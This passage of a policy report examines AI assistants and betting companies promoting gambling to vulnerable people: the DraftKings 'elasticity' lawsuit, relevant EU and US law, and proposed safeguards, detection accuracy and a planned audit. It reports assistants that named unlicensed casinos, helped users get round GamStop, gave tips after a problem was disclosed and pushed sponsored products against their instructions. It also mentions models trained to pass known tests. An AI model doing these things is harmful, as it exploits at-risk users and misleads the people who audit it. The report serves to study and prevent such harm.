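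The plaintiff alleges that in 2023 DraftKings, one of the largest American betting companies, began building a model to predict how much each online casino customer would lose for each promotion they received. It allegedly labelled customers with low scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer offers, while sending "elastic" customers more emails, texts and notifications. Former employees also said that DraftKings had sidelined another model that would have scored customers' risk of problem gambling.

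A score like this can favor people whose losses rise most with offers over people who lose the most. Suppose one customer loses $500 a month with or without offers, and another loses $50 without them and $110 with them. Before the cost of the offers, the company earns nothing extra from the first customer and an extra $60 a month from the second, so the model would select the second. In the Irish experiment, inducements had a larger effect on people with higher problem-gambling scores, so such a model could end up targeting people at risk even if nobody designed it to.

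The plaintiff's case rests on DraftKings' privacy notices, which say that the company may use customers' information to assess whether they are playing responsibly. The plaintiff argues that DraftKings broke this promise by using the same information to encourage losses. DraftKings can reply that "may" describes an option, not a promise. No court has ruled on the claims, and DraftKings denies wrongdoing (ReadWrite, *DraftKings AI*, 2026). Massachusetts regulators have told their staff to question the company and to survey how licensed betting companies use AI (Tupikova, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*, 2026). Maine's regulators are monitoring the matter.

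*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how Pearson, a reporter, tested DraftKings' safeguards by imitating a compulsive gambler and lost $10,000. The day after he lost $1,800 by chasing losses, DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme. The first message he received about responsible gambling was required by law, not prompted by his betting. This was only one account, but it suggests that DraftKings responded to heavy losses with marketing sooner than with safeguards.

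Other plaintiffs have tried different legal theories. New York customers allege that misleading promotions led them to bet more (Loevy's *DraftKings NY Complaint*, 2025). Colorado bettors allege that "deceptive interface design patterns" caused them to place live bets they did not intend (Law360's *Online Bettors Target DraftKings Over Shifting Sport Odds*). Three people in New Orleans argue that the DraftKings and FanDuel apps are defective products (Tupikova's *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design*, 2026). The Louisiana theory could apply most widely, because it does not depend on a false statement or a broken promise.

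### The verdict on addictive social media

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable over the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

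One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and $6 million is very little to either company. But many similar claims are pending, and the case offers a way around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That section generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and notifications instead of the posts.

A deployer may have less protection under section 230, because its own model writes the replies. It could still argue that the replies are free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability suit over a Character.AI chatbot proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the point in that case. A jury might have less sympathy for an adult who chose to open a betting account than for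 the Los Angeles plaintiff, who was a child when her use began.

### Laws that could reach conversation

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. A casino that sells its own games is usually not an online platform, and a private chat with an assistant probably isn't either. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

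The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may therefore be more useful. It bans businesses from hiding that a higher place in search results was paid for, claiming that a product helps people win at games of chance, and giving the impression that something is legal to sell when it is not. The last ban seems to fit the chatbots that called unlicensed casinos legal. But the directive applies to businesses that promote or sell a product, so a deployer that earns nothing from the casino may fall outside it.

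Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied directly to AI systems since February 2025. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

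An assistant that urged a user in heavy debt to win the money back could plausibly break the second ban. The law covers effects as well as aims, so a deployer could not defend itself merely by saying it had not intended harm. It is less clear whether gambling disorder counts as a disability. Under the act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative, which would help a deployer whose assistant only named a licensed sponsor.

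The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

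An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final version therefore does little about engagement. It also has no rule on gambling and excludes chatbots used only for customer service, which probably include some betting companies' assistants.

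Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal reintroduced the SAFE Bet Act in the US Congress in March 2025. The bill would ban betting companies from using AI to track individual customers' gambling, create personalised offers or design products such as bets on the next play. It would address the kind of model at issue in the DraftKings suit, but it is aimed at sports betting businesses, so it would probably not apply to a general assistant that recommended a casino.

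### Buttons and sentences

Some dark patterns have close equivalents in conversation. If a betting company's chatbot handles account closures, it can obstruct them by asking for reasons or offering a free bet each time the customer repeats the request. The Amazon order calls this a "save offer", which it defines as an attempt to keep a customer who is trying to cancel, including by presenting a "reason to retain an agreement". The definition depends on the message's purpose rather than its wording, so a regulator could apply it to speech.

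The comparison is weaker when the assistant is giving advice. A court can order Amazon to replace a button, and every customer then sees the new one. Banning a sentence achieves little, because a model can express the same idea in many other ways. The sentence may also be harmless in another conversation. "You clearly know your football" is friendly to someone discussing a match, but could be manipulative to someone deciding whether to bet their rent. *DarkBench* used other models to make such judgements.

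Inspectors have to sample an assistant's conversations. If it encourages risky betting in 2 per cent of relevant conversations, an inspector who tries 100 of them has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no examples (0.98 to the power of 100). About 150 would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Even then, an inspector with a new account might miss an assistant that encourages only people who seem gullible from their saved chats.

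Proving what an assistant told a person may be easier than proving what a website once looked like, because the chat log preserves every word. Proving that those words changed the person's decision is harder. In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. If the persuasion put nobody off, it caused about 56 per cent of the sponsored choices in that group, but nobody could say which ones. Article 5 of the AI Act covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so such statistical evidence could matter in cases under it.

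Intent is difficult to establish for both interface designs and an assistant's wording. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that a complex development process can produce manipulative designs by accident. A company might test two versions of a page, keep the more profitable one and never ask why it works. Internal records can provide evidence of intent. In the Amazon case, the FTC had messages in which employees described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer", and the DraftKings suit draws on reporting about research memos and customer experiments. A system prompt could also be evidence of a deployer's intent, but if the assistant had learned from users' ratings to encourage betting, investigators would need the training data and the company's own test results.

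## Which safeguards for assistants the evidence supports

Lawsuits over manipulative design usually begin after people have been harmed, and they take years. Companies that make AI assistants can act sooner by limiting who pays them, changing how their models answer, or letting outsiders check the results. Researchers have tested a few of these safeguards on assistants, almost always with products other than gambling. The case for the rest depends on studies of ordinary betting marketing or on reasoning about incentives.

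### Controls on money

A ban on gambling adverts removes the most direct reason for a deployer to promote betting. The evidence for it is indirect but fairly good, since television adverts, direct messages and bonuses all seem to make existing bettors bet more. OpenAI's fast-growing advertising sales suggest that the ban costs a large general assistant little, but it is expensive for a tipster site that depends on betting commissions.

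When governments restricted their marketing, betting companies found other channels, and with assistants they would probably use outside tools. Deployers can't rely on browser ad blockers' lists to filter out a tool's adverts. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the main list matched only 4.5 per cent of the advert links in their sample. Nearly half of the links start at the tool maker's own web address, so blocking them would also block the tool's ordinary content. A ban therefore needs to cover what the assistant repeats from tools as well as what the deployer sells.

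Keeping all adverts out of conversations about betting or distress protects people when an advert could do the most damage. It also stops adverts for other products that can harm a gambler, such as personal loans. OpenAI has such a rule, but no published test measures how often its software fails to recognise a troubled user. The British rulings on search adverts show that automatic matching can put a casino advert in front of someone looking for help.

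Deployers can also loosen a placement rule within months. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations about medical advice. The search-software firm SE Ranking later found adverts on 28.69 per cent of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64 per cent in Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Because those prompts were commercial, the figure does not show that adverts reached people in distress. It suggests that outsiders could monitor a rule about gambling in the same way.

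A ban on revenue share would stop a deployer from earning more when a customer loses more. Nobody appears to have compared how affiliates behave under revenue share and under flat fees, so the case for a ban rests on the earlier arithmetic, in which a few heavy losers supplied most of the deployer's income. A betting company could avoid the ban by paying a higher flat fee for customers likely to lose heavily, and any flat fee would still reward the deployer for bringing in a customer who makes a first deposit. Banning all referral payments from betting companies would be simpler. It would badly hurt affiliates such as Better Collective, but no general assistant is known to depend on such payments.

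Separating the advertising system from the model that writes the answers prevents advertisers from paying to shape what the assistant writes. OpenAI says ChatGPT works this way, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US*. The book experiment directly supports this safeguard, because putting sponsored books at the top of the list influenced people far less than telling the chatbot to persuade them.

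Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT shows adverts below its replies and separate from them. An audit of layout cannot show whether money influences the system prompt or the training. Separating adverts from replies also does not keep out casino marketing that the assistant picks up from the web. A deployer that separates them gives up a more persuasive kind of advert, which advertisers would probably pay more for.

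### Controls on what the assistant says

Training has had one clear success in keeping a model from promoting a harmful sponsored product. In the payday loan test by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders, unlike the other nine models.

A deployer might try to get the same result with an instruction, which is cheaper than training. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its sponsored flight recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, this kind of instruction backfired on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests. A deployer that relies on an instruction has to test it on the model it uses.

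The training could teach a model to decline to promote a sponsor to a person who mentions debt, self-exclusion or losses they cannot afford, while still explaining odds to anyone. A business that wants to promote gambling regardless can pick a more compliant model, or download one and retrain it. Developers can close the accounts of customers who misuse their models through an API, but they cannot cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy.

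Software could check betting sites against a licence register before the user sees a reply. It would work out which country the user is in, compare each site's name and web address with the regulator's list, and remove any site that is missing. KVA's testers made the same comparison after the fact to find the unlicensed casinos that assistants had named in the Netherlands. No published study has tested an assistant with an automatic check, but it would be cheap to build and should prevent many of those errors. It would fail for users who hide their location, and it cannot settle disputed cases such as election contracts in Texas.

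When someone asks for casinos outside GamStop, the assistant should name none and offer help instead, because even a licensed one could harm that person. CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026), a campaign group's summary of British tests, reports that only two of the chatbots told users what to do if they were worried about their gambling. Meta AI replied to a request for sites outside the scheme that "GamStop's restrictions can be a real pain!"

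Assistants also need to remember when someone discloses a gambling problem. In CNET's test, two chatbots gave betting tips straight after a question that mentioned a gambling problem. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit, found a similar weakness in conversations about teenagers' mental health, where chatbots failed to recognise that several symptoms together pointed to a crisis. One remedy, which nobody appears to have tested for gambling, would be to save the disclosure as a short note and add it to the system prompt for every later reply, so that the assistant still has it after hundreds of messages about football.

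The note could also be wrong. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (Smith, Reiter and Peters, 2023) describes how human readers labelled 504 posts from a German gambling forum and set aside 11 as inconclusive. In some of those 11, the writer asked about addiction in a way that hinted at a personal problem without stating it. An assistant will face the same doubt when a worried sister or a student asks about addiction. Users should therefore be able to see, correct and delete the note.

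An assistant that offers help could reach people whom treatment services never see. Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling*, cite an estimate that about 71 per cent of people with a gambling problem have never sought treatment. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* describes a way to check the advice assistants give. Its researchers wrote nine prompts based on the PGSI questionnaire, put them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and asked experienced treatment professionals to assess the replies. Such assessments can establish whether advice is sound but not whether gamblers act on it. An offer of help is easy to make, but users would probably stop reading it if it followed every question about sport.

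Dropping time spent as a target would remove a reward for keeping a bettor talking. The closest evidence, from the simulated gamblers and the withdrawn GPT-4o update, concerns users' approval rather than time spent, so a deployer should be equally suspicious of approval ratings. The rule has to cover release decisions as well as training. Following it could be expensive, since new models substantially raised engagement with Meta's AI characters. Some of that gain presumably came from better conversations, which a company could still reward by asking users weeks later whether the assistant had helped them.

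### Disclosure, user prompts, testing and liability

Labels have done little to change what people choose, but they help regulators and researchers find paid content. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every advert from an outside tool carry standard fields stating that it is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why the tool selected it, what the commercial relationship is, and where the link leads. The app would display these fields itself, so users would see the label even if the model left it out. A dishonest tool maker could leave the fields blank, but the app could catch some of these cases by checking the links for affiliate codes.

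A user's own request is free and can be very effective, as asking for a neutral table was with flights, but a person chasing losses is unlikely to think of making one.

Peigné and Portocarrero showed that a few reporters can expose a fault across seven assistants, although outside testing does not protect anyone by itself. Testers can also look for unlabelled promotion. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, sorted videos into formal adverts, promotions that creators had disclosed, and undisclosed promotions, which it recognised from signs such as discount codes. On 113 videos, its automatic classification agreed with one human reviewer 90 per cent of the time and with another 88 per cent. A deployer could train its model to pass a known set of questions, so testers need to keep some questions private. They also need to repeat the test after each update.

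Legal liability gives a deployer a reason to prevent harm even when nobody is testing its assistant. Wu and colleagues mention two precedents. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. In 2020 the FTC brought a complaint against the company behind LendEDU, a comparison site, over rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. An assistant that ranked betting sites by commission would do much the same thing.

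The precedents are less useful against a deployer that earned nothing from the recommendation, or one in a country that ignores foreign judgments. Gamblers would also have trouble proving that a particular reply caused their losses. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, might lead deployers to refuse to answer harmless questions about sport.

### How well software can find people at risk

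Some of these safeguards work only if the assistant recognises which users are in trouble. Suppose 1 per cent of an assistant's 100,000 users have a gambling problem, and a detector flags 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the other users unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a gambling problem | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
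| Do not | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, or about 14 per cent, are correct. The detector is reasonably good, but people without a problem are so numerous that a 5 per cent error rate among them produces most of the flags. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

share correct = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the share of users who have the problem. If the deployer ran the detector only on people who often ask about betting, and 10 per cent of them had a problem, 64 per cent of the flags would be correct.

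Smith and colleagues' study gives an idea of what software can detect from text alone. They trained a language model on the labelled forum posts, about 28 per cent of which contained signs of problem gambling. Its flags were correct 95 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines that precision with sensitivity, was 0.71, implying that it found about 57 per cent of the relevant posts. If its error rates stayed the same where only 1 per cent of posts were relevant, about a third of its flags would be correct.

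Earlier models that other researchers trained on Reddit posts had the opposite weakness. These models found 98 or 99 per cent of the relevant posts, but only 16 or 26 per cent of their flags were correct. Smith and colleagues suggest that poor training data was one cause, because the earlier researchers had treated every post in a gambling-addiction forum as a sign of addiction.

Betting companies have much better data, since they record every bet and deposit. *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025) reviewed 68 studies of such records, 43 of which tried to predict which customers were at risk. It rated the predictions as strong in 20 studies, moderate in 9 and weak in 14. The review had to leave out many commercial tools because their makers did not explain how they worked, so the accuracy of the software betting companies actually use is largely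 unknown.

The published figures are also hard to compare because the studies define success differently. *Online Problem Gambling* describes an analysis of 530 sports bettors' first month of play. In a high-risk group, 70 per cent later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. But people also close accounts for reasons other than a gambling problem, and the figure leaves out anyone the method missed.

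*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* used customers' own answers instead and reports "high accuracy". Its two models had AUC scores of 0.73 and 0.67, according to *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random problem gambler above a random customer who is not one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Ghaharian and colleagues call only scores above 0.75 "strong". The same study found that many problem gamblers never self-exclude and that some people who self-exclude are not problem gamblers. Fifteen of the 43 predictive studies nevertheless trained their models to predict self-exclusion. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a newer review, did not combine results across studies because the studies used different data and measures.

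Ghaharian and colleagues scored the evidence for 65 warning signs of problem gambling and found the best evidence for deposits and withdrawals, which an assistant normally cannot see. The time of day when a person gambles, which an assistant could observe, scored below average. A question about roulette asked at three in the morning is therefore a weak reason to suspect a problem.

### Matching the response to the signal

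A mild response makes sense when most flags are wrong. In the example there are about 6.2 false alarms for every correct flag, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person with a problem more than that many times as much as it bothers a person without one. A sentence about setting a deposit limit could easily meet that test, because everyone else loses only a few seconds, but locking people out of all sports questions probably would not.

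Betting companies already grade their responses to some extent. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of 52 Swedish betting companies' plans for protecting customers, found that most companies sort customers into three or four levels of risk, although the weaker plans defined risk inconsistently. An assistant could use a similar scale:

| What the user says | Possible response |
|---|---|
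| Asks how odds work or who might win | Answer normally |
| Wants to win back tonight's losses | Explain the likely further loss, and mention no bonuses |
| Returns to the subject of losses for several days | Ask whether gambling is causing trouble, and offer help |
| Says they have a gambling problem or have self-excluded | Name no betting sites, and offer help and blocking tools |

Deployers should start with the last row, which needs hardly any detection because the user has stated the problem. The assistants in the casino tests failed on this kind of request, and a firm response would rarely affect anyone by mistake.

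### Self-exclusion for assistants

A simple way to extend self-exclusion to assistants would be a setting that tells the assistant never to recommend betting sites, show gambling adverts or give betting tips. The setting could take effect at once but take a week to switch off, so that users couldn't undo it in a moment of temptation. The deployer would need no outside data, and the user would have chosen the restriction. However, the setting would help only people who thought to turn it on.

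The other way is to connect assistants to registers such as GamStop. A person who joined the register could tick a box to notify the assistants they use. Ghaharian and colleagues describe early attempts to share information between betting companies, including GamProtect in Britain and a planned clearing house in the United States. Neither was designed for AI companies, and most countries lack the systems or the laws to share such data even between betting companies.

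Connecting an assistant to the register would reveal to an AI company that a named person probably has a gambling problem, and a leak could affect that person's job or marriage. The company would also have to match identities, which is difficult for people who use an assistant without logging in. A deployer that uses past chats to choose adverts, as OpenAI does, would have to ensure that its advertising system could use the record only to block adverts, never to select them. These risks are a good reason to begin with the voluntary setting and to connect a register only when the user asks.

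There is little evidence on how much good self-exclusion from an assistant would do. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* cites a study which found that people who returned to online gambling after excluding themselves spent as much as before. Those who never returned may have benefited more. Self-exclusion from an assistant would also be easy to evade by opening a rival's app or starting a new account. It might still help by adding a delay, since the experiments on dark patterns suggest that a few extra steps can greatly change what people do.

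### Objections

Adults may gamble legally in many countries, and most gamblers in the British survey felt positive or neutral about it. An assistant that refuses to discuss betting treats all of them as if they had a gambling problem. This is a strong objection to blanket refusals and to acting on secret risk scores. It is a much weaker objection to restrictions on payment for promotion, which leave people free to bet and make the advice they get more honest. Self-exclusion supports autonomy because the person has decided in advance how they want others to treat them.

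The hardest case is a person who has self-excluded and now says they have changed their mind. Self-exclusion is meant to bind people through moments like this, so the assistant has reason to decline to name a casino, though someone who accepts Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction might say it should respect the latest decision. Declining also does not prevent the person from finding a casino elsewhere.

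Refusals may send people to worse sources. A bettor who gets no answer from ChatGPT can search the web and may land on the same affiliate pages that assistants have been repeating. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The risk is a good reason to answer ordinary questions well, with licensed sites and clear terms, so that most bettors don't need to look elsewhere. An assistant that lists casinos for someone trying to get round GamStop is itself one of the worse sources.

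Advertising also pays for free access, which most of ChatGPT's users rely on. Without adverts, many of them might get a worse service or none. But a ban on gambling adverts would leave nearly all other advertising in place. Wu and colleagues add that if sponsorship distorts the answers, a free assistant is worth less to the people it is meant to help.

OpenAI already lets free users turn adverts off in return for fewer free messages a day, according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails*. A deployer could waive the lower limit for anyone who turned on a gambling exclusion. The waiver would cost some revenue, and a few people would claim it just to avoid adverts, but no one would have to accept a worse service in return for protection.

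### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "directly tested" means that researchers have tried the safeguard on an assistant, or compared assistants with and without it. It does not mean that the safeguard worked, or that the test involved gambling.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Basis | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban gambling adverts | Supported by analogy | Other betting marketing increases betting | Data deals and outside tools |
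| Keep adverts out of betting and distress chats | Supported by analogy | Search adverts have reached people seeking help | Distress the software misses |
| Ban pay linked to losses | Untested | Arithmetic of affiliate contracts | Higher flat fees for likely heavy losers |
| Separate adverts from answers | Directly tested | Books: placement influenced people far less than persuasion | Bias in the model's training |
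| Train models to decline | Directly tested | Payday loans: one model almost never promoted them | Choosing a more compliant model |
| Check licence registers | Untested | Tests have found the fault but not tried the remedy | A hidden location |
| Remember a disclosed problem | Untested | Tests have found the fault but not tried the remedy | Logging out |
| Offer help | Untested | Specialists have assessed replies, not results | Ignoring the offer |
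| Drop time spent as a target | Supported by analogy | Training on approval has rewarded bad advice | Choosing releases by usage |
| Label paid content | Directly tested | Books: little effect on choices | Labels that users overlook |
| User prompts | Directly tested | Flights: very effective | Users who never ask |
| Outside testing | Directly tested | Reporters found unlicensed casinos in replies | Training the model to pass |
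| Legal liability | Supported by analogy | Amazon had to change its sign-up and cancellation pages | Working from abroad |
| Detect users at risk | Supported by analogy | Betting accounts and forum posts: mixed accuracy | Users who reveal little |
| Self-exclusion for assistants | Untested | Gambling registers | Another assistant |

### An audit that would isolate the incentive

An audit could test whether a commercial incentive makes an assistant more likely to promote gambling by giving the same model the same messages under three system prompts. The first would mention no betting company. The second would name two licensed companies as sources of odds, with no payment involved. The third would name the same two as sponsors that pay for each new customer. The second prompt is needed because naming a company may by itself lead a model to mention it more. The auditors should choose the companies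 at random for each conversation, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, so that a famous brand does not distort the result.

The audit would need at least four kinds of simulated user: a casual football fan, someone who has lost £300 that evening, someone who mentioned a gambling problem twenty messages earlier, and someone who has just joined GamStop. Each would end by asking where to bet on tonight's match. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harmful replies from 5 to 10 per cent, the auditors would need about 435 conversations for each combination of prompt and user. The 12 combinations would require 5,220 conversations per model, which software can generate cheaply.

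For each reply, the auditors would record whether it named a sponsor, encouraged a bet, disclosed the payment and offered help. Software could label most of the replies, but gambling treatment professionals should check a sample without knowing which prompt produced each one. *Just Ask for a Table* shows why checking matters. In an early version of that study, the judging software was given the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. The word "sponsoring" appeared in the reasoning, so the software counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. It measured concealment at 3 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original study. The auditors should publish their code and the full replies so that others can find such errors.

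Outsiders can run this audit on models they reach through an API, but they cannot remove the commercial incentives in a public product. For ChatGPT or Gemini, the deployer would have to provide a version without adverts or partnerships, or a regulator would have to require one. Otherwise, auditors could compare free accounts that carry adverts with paid accounts that don't, although the two may run different models.

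If harmful replies increased only when the companies were paying, that would strengthen the case for banning gambling sponsorship. If these replies were equally common under all three prompts, payment would not be the main cause, and deployers should prioritise better training and licence checks.
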